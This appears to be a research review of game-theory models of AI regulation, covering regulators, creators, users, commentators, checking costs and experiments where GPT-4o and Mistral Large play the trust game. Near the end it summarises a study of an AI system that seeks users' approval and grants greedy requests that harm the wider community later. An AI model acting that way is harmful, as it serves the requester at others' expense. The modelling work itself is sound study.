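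At an enforcement cost of 5, conditional trust can make users worse off. If ε is positive, users who trust unconditionally get some benefit from adopting an unsafe system. Conditional trusters refuse it and get nothing, and Alalawi and colleagues found that adoption fell. This counts as a loss only because the model has no third parties whom unsafe AI could harm. However, conditional trust also lowers the reward needed to make enforcement worthwhile for regulators at this cost. When every creator is unsafe, the reward must exceed 5.5 if users trust unconditionally, but only 1.5 if they trust conditionally, because an enforcing regulator then also regains its funding of 4.

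The funding works rather like a vigilant payment, with users in the place of the government. Unlike with vigilant payments, an idle regulator loses funding even when all creators are safe, because conditional trusters abandon it. But these users must be able to tell a regulator that looks and finds nothing from one that isn't looking, which is harder than noticing an incident.

### What if some users trust blindly?

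The third version has no users who trust unconditionally, and this omission matters. At TCC, blind and conditional trusters would both adopt a safe system and earn bU, so blind trust could spread by chance. If checking a regulator's reputation takes any effort, blind trusters would earn slightly more.

Only some users need to check on the regulator. If a share q of users trusts conditionally and the rest trust blindly, a regulator that stops enforcing loses q·bR and saves cR. It keeps enforcing as long as q is above cR/bR, or 12.5% with the paper's numbers. Below that share, regulators stop enforcing, creators stop complying, and users who trust blindly get an unsafe system.

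In groups of 100 this happens often. If ε = −0.5, there is no reward for catches, and users try blind trust, conditional trust and no trust equally often, the fixation formula puts the population at TCC about 40% of the time and at NDD about half the time. When blind trust is not an option, the population is at TCC more than 99% of the time. Conditional trust always brings the population back to TCC eventually, but the lasting safety in the paper's results depends on the assumption that users never trust blindly.

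*Trust or Check?* (2026), which addresses a related problem, defines trust as checking a partner's actions less often and distinguishes trust from adoption.

### Free and accurate reputations

Once everyone is at TCC, conditional trust gives regulators a reason to enforce even if users often misjudge them. If users misjudge a regulator with probability e, whether or not it enforces, then enforcing earns (1 − e)bR − cR and not enforcing earns e·bR. Enforcing therefore earns more if (1 − 2e)bR > cR. With bR = 4, users could be wrong up to about 44% of the time when cR is 0.5, and up to 12.5% when cR is 3.

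Mistakes do more damage at NDD, where they put conditional trusters at a disadvantage. With ε = −1 and an error rate of 5%, a conditional truster loses 0.2 on average by adopting unsafe systems that it believes someone has checked. This lowers the chance that one conditional truster's strategy spreads through a group of 100 users from 1% to about 0.3%.

Faked reputations would be a bigger problem than random errors. If a regulator could look strict for less than cR, it would keep its funding and save the difference, and the creators it pretended to inspect could cut corners without being punished. The model assumes this can't happen, but real regulators whose income depends on adoption would have a strong reason to try it.

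### Caught products and absent rivals

An unsafe creator that gets caught pays a penalty of 1.5 but still sells its product, and the user still adopts it. That is realistic for a fine, but many regulators can also take a product off the market. A ban would protect the user, and the creator would lose its whole benefit of 4. The regulator would also lose its funding, which depends on adoption, so it has a motive to fine unsafe products and leave them on sale. In the reward version, the reward would have to exceed 5 to make enforcement against unsafe creators worthwhile for the regulator, whereas 1 is enough without a ban. Under conditional trust, TCC would remain stable, but regulators would have no reason to start enforcing at NDD unless the reward was above 1.

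The model also assumes that enforcing regulators catch every unsafe creator. This assumption matters less, because creators would still comply if regulators caught only a share d of the unsafe ones, as long as d·u > cP. With the paper's numbers, d must be above a third. Bova's good regulators, who catch 60%, would meet this condition.

The lack of competition between creators matters more. Cutting corners saves a creator 0.5 in this model, but it can win the whole prize in a short race. If an unsafe creator also took more than 1 unit of business from a safe competitor, its total gain would exceed the penalty of 1.5, and TCC would break down even with perfect regulators and attentive users. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not fully capture the race between AI companies, and they expect competition to keep even relatively safety-minded companies from striking the best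 balance.

The team also acknowledges that players in the model have very few options, whereas real users choose between AI systems and companies can move to countries with lighter rules. Regulators in different countries compete, and the team suggests modelling them as loosely connected islands that copy more successful islands. They call for real-world evidence to test the model's predictions.

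### The policy advice

Two recommendations follow from the condition bR > cR. The first is to make good enforcement affordable. Alalawi and colleagues note that evaluators compete with AI companies for expensive hardware and scarce experts. They want governments to build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, citing Britain's AI Safety Institute as an example, and to subsidise organisations that show promise in making regulation more effective. In the model, such a subsidy helps only if it depends on enforcement. A flat grant also goes to idle regulators, so it doesn't change the difference in payoff between them and regulators that enforce the rules.

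The second is to help users tell good regulators from bad ones. Alalawi and colleagues recommend a register of AI models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system. Regulators could also publish their planned tests in advance and explain later how they dealt with surprises. This would help users recognise a careful inspection that finds nothing. Academics and commentators could pass the information on, and large businesses that serve many users of their own would especially need it. If an eighth of users is enough to keep regulators honest, a few big customers who read the reports might keep them honest for everyone else.

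The rest of the advice from Alalawi and colleagues is less closely tied to the model. They suggest that public regulators monitor the size of training runs and fine companies whose systems cause serious economic harm, and that governments coordinate internationally. The fines correspond to u, although the first version shows that they achieve nothing without a regulator willing to impose them. The model doesn't include training runs or countries, so the proposals for monitoring and international coordination need support from outside it.

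## Later studies with language models, media and users who check

Conditional trust works in the 2024 model because users know, at no cost and without error, whether a regulator enforces the rules. Members of the same team have since modelled what happens when somebody has to pay to find this out, and have had language models play the trust game. Alalawi did not co-author these follow-ups.

### Commentators who have to investigate

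*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth group, commentators, to the trust model. Commentators are journalists and other opinion leaders who advise users for or against adopting an AI system. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in April 2026.

A commentator who investigates pays c_I, always gives correct advice and earns b_I in reputation. One who doesn't investigate pays nothing but is wrong with probability p_w, and wrong advice costs c_w in reputation. (The text of the paper once defines p_w the other way round, but the payoff tables use it as the chance of a mistake.) If a share y of users follows the advice, investigating pays when

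c_I < y·p_w(b_I + c_w).

In the simulations, advice given without an investigation is right half the time (p_w = 0.5). If every user follows the advice and b_I and c_w are both 1, a commentator gains by investigating at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. For the commentator to gain at the higher cost, b_I would have to be above 9. A commentator with no followers never gains by investigating.

What users learn depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they investigate creators, users adopt only safe systems, so an unsafe creator loses its whole benefit of 4 rather than just a penalty of 1.5. Creators therefore comply even without enforcement, regulators stop enforcing, and the population settles at TCD. This happens even when enforcement is too expensive for regulators.

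If commentators investigate regulators, users adopt only when the regulator enforces the rules, as in the conditional-trust version. TCC then lasts under the two earlier conditions, bR > cR and u > cP, as long as investigating also gives commentators a net benefit.

The mechanism fails when investigating costs too much or commentators have too little reputation at stake. If commentators guess at random, they recommend safe and unsafe systems equally often, so a creator that spends money on safety gets nothing in return. In simulations with an investigation cost of 5 and low reputational stakes, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Users kept following the advice because these simulations assumed that even unsafe AI was slightly useful. Balabanova and colleagues recommend making creators and regulators more transparent, as well as AI systems, to make investigations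 cheaper.

The model probably overstates how durable good reporting is. It keeps p_w at 0.5 even when every creator is safe, although a commentator could then recommend every product without investigating and always be right. Investigating would bring no extra reputation, so commentators would have the same reason to stop as regulators who depend on bounties for their income.

### When readers pay for the reporting

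*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the regulator. One of its examples is from May 2024, when Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer spread on social media and then in the press, and Google adjusted the feature.

In this model, the users pay for the reporting. Each user either always adopts the product, never adopts it, follows a careful news outlet, or follows a free one that is right half the time. In one example, a user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. The careful outlet costs 0.05 and is right 90% of the time. A creator earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product and pays 0.2 to make the product safe.

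With these numbers, readers do best by following the careful outlet when between 30% and 88% of creators are safe. Below that range they do better never adopting, and above it they do better always adopting. This leads to a cycle. Readers who follow the outlet make safety profitable, so more creators become safe, until readers can save money by adopting everything. Creators then have less reason to be safe, and unsafe products spread until the outlet is worth paying for again.

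Only readers of the careful outlet give creators a reason to be safe, since all other users treat safe and unsafe products alike. If a share m of users reads it and it is right with probability q, safety pays when

m(2q − 1)·0.4 > (cost of safety).

In the example, m has to be above 62.5%. Even if everyone read the outlet, it would have to be right more than 75% of the time. An outlet that is right 90% of the time isn't worth reading at a price above 0.21, whatever the share of safe creators.

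The outcome can also depend on the starting mix. The example produced lasting cycles when half of the creators were safe at the start, but it ended with only unsafe products and no adoption when 45% were safe. With slightly different costs, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes, and 38.6% ended in this collapse. Small populations in which players sometimes switched strategies at random did better, and recovered from the collapse even when they started in it.

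This kind of reporting works only because readers refuse products that would harm them. They have no such reason to refuse a product that harms other people, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out harm to society. The pizza answer was also an easy case, since anyone could see the problem in a screenshot. Careful reporting would cost more if reporters needed expensive tests to find a flaw.

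### Trust as checking less often

In *Trust or Check?*, Adeela Bashir, Zhao Song and colleagues define trust as checking less often. Earlier models, including their own group's, had equated trust with adoption, but a person can adopt a language model and still verify every answer. Researchers can also measure how often people and machines check.

In their model, a user meets the same creator ten times. Regulators make no choices, and the rules appear only as a penalty that an unsafe creator pays whenever a user adopts its product. Let k be the cost of checking once per round, and let the other symbols keep their meanings from the trust model. With bU = 4 and ε = −0.2, the five user strategies earn the following per round:

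| User strategy | With a safe creator | With an unsafe creator |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat: check every round and stop adopting after an unsafe one | 4 − k | −0.08 − k |
| Tit for tat, but after three safe rounds in a row check only a quarter of the time | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k |
| Tit for tat, but after three unsafe rounds in a row refuse and check only a quarter of the time | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k |

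Bashir and colleagues ran the model with a safety cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1. A safe creator then earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. An unsafe creator earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks. A user who checks buys from it only once in ten rounds, so it averages 0.39 per round from that user. If all users are willing to adopt, a creator therefore earns more by being safe as long as more than about 11% of them check.

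Three outcomes can be stable in a very large population:

- Users refuse AI and creators make it unsafe. This is stable whenever unsafe AI harms users.
- Users adopt unsafe AI without checking. This is stable if unsafe AI is still of some use to them and the penalty is below the cost of safety.
- Users adopt safe AI without checking. This is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

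The runs began with equal shares of every strategy. When checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly, all creators soon became safe, and the most common users were those who give up after three unsafe rounds. When the reduction, k, was 0.5, an eighth of what a safe system is worth to a user, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles. At k = 1, users who never check took over, creators exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

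As the cost of checking, k, rises, checking gives users the best payoff over a narrower range of shares of safe creators. At k = 0.1, some form of checking is better than both blind adoption and refusal when between 3% and 93% of creators are safe. The range is 8% to 49% at k = 0.5 and only 16% to 20% at k = 1. When k is high, users who notice that products are getting worse therefore go almost directly from blind adoption to refusal.

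Creators may not stay safe forever, even when checking costs users little. The penalty in these runs is lower than the cost of safety, so by the paper's conditions universal safety isn't stable. When all creators are safe, users who never check avoid the checking cost k and slowly spread, until too few users check to keep creators safe. But at k = 0.1, checking would be worthwhile again as soon as about 7% of creators were unsafe, so any lapse should be short.

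Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with trial and error, so that each player learned from its own results. At k = 1, enough users then kept checking to keep creators safe, but safety still disappeared at k = 2. When players made random choices 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of creators were safe even at k = 2. Faster learning had the opposite effect, and safety disappeared at k = 1.5. Lowering the cost of checking helped under both kinds of learning, but the cost at which safety disappeared depended on how players learned.

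The condition that the penalty must exceed the cost of safety is harder to meet when regulators punish only some unsafe creators. The model charges the penalty every time, but if regulators impose a fine of 1.5 on one unsafe creator in fifteen, the average penalty is only 0.1. Regulators make no choices in this model, so it also leaves out the main difficulty of the trust model, which was giving them a reason to impose the fine. Creators still don't compete with one another, and Han and colleagues list as an open question when users' trust slows down a risky race and when it speeds one up.

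### Language models play the trust game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two large language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the trust game. They used FAIRGAME, a program that turns a payoff table into a written prompt and records the model's choice. In each game, the same model played the user, the creator and the regulator. The payoffs were those of the trust model, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 or 5 and ε at −0.1 or 0.2.

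In single games without conditional trust, GPT-4o agents mostly refused to trust, while Mistral agents often ended at TCC, even when enforcement was expensive. With conditional trust, GPT-4o agents became more trusting and more compliant at both enforcement costs, but Mistral agents moved to NDD. The evolutionary model leads to TCC when enforcement is cheap, so with conditional trust only GPT-4o matched it in that case.

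Some of these choices make no sense as attempts to earn more. At ε = 0.2 and without conditional trust, a user who trusts earns at least 0.8 whatever the others do, and a user who refuses earns nothing. GPT-4o agents still mostly refused when enforcement cost 5. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models picked up people's wariness of AI from their training data. They also mention that language models have trouble with mathematical reasoning, so the agents may have misread the payoffs.

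When GPT-4o played the roles, creators and regulators cooperated at first but less so over ten rounds, while users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation dipped and then recovered. The paper is inconsistent about repeated games with conditional trust. Its results section describes Mistral agents as mostly trusting, but its discussion concludes that users would not trust.

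The favourable result for GPT-4o also rarely held when Buscemi and colleagues gave one agent at a time a personality, such as that of a strict regulator or a risk-taking user. In this further set of single games with conditional trust, NDD became the main outcome for both models in nearly every variant.

Balabanova and colleagues used the same program and two models for their game with commentators. As in their equations, commentators investigated when they had enough reputation to gain. But the prompt printed in the paper does not specify which option stands for which behaviour. It describes the uncooperative behaviour of the regulator, the creator and the user first, while "Option A" in the list of payoffs is the cooperative choice. A model that matched options to behaviours by order would get three of the four roles backwards.

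These experiments test language models, not people. The agents don't copy more successful players, and their choices change with the language model and the wording of the prompt. Buscemi and colleagues think the results could be useful in practice if organisations let AI agents help draft rules for AI. However, choosing between two options in a payoff table is very different from drafting a rule.

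Both models are now well out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the trust game with newer ones. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends FAIRGAME to the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a common pool, not the trust game. Newer models may well give different results. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models. An earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, with a different design, ranked GPT-4o below models from Anthropic and Google on cooperation.

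### Human players and outside authors

No one seems to have run the trust game with human players either. The closest experiment is the race by Fernández Domingos and Han, which had no users or regulators and showed each player for free what the rival had just done. Participants' appetite for risk, measured before the race by choices between gambles, did not predict unsafe development, although Fernández Domingos and Han had expected it to. But for a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe as if the rival had been safe. Conditional trust also depends on people reacting to what others visibly do, but a user deciding whether to rely on a regulator is in a very different position from a company watching its rival.

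Authors outside the group appear to have made little use of the trust model so far. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) cites it as related work but does not test or criticise it. That paper uses the same kind of evolutionary model to study two competing AI systems. One seeks its users' approval, and the other audits each request and tries to limit harm to the whole community. Users compare experiences, and once enough of them have switched to the auditing system, the rest tend to follow.

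The trust model assumes, without examining it, that the rules measure safety correctly. One of Lewis-Sandy's results suggests how this assumption could fail. In the example, a community tells the audited system that it values honesty above all. The system then turns down dishonest requests but grants greedy ones, which please the person asking and harm everyone else much later. If the system is useful enough to individual users, it can still take over, and by then no rival is left whose record would give people a reason to switch. The same could happen at TCC in the trust model. If the rules missed some long-term harm, users would still adopt, creators comply and regulators enforce, because their payoffs would not include that harm.
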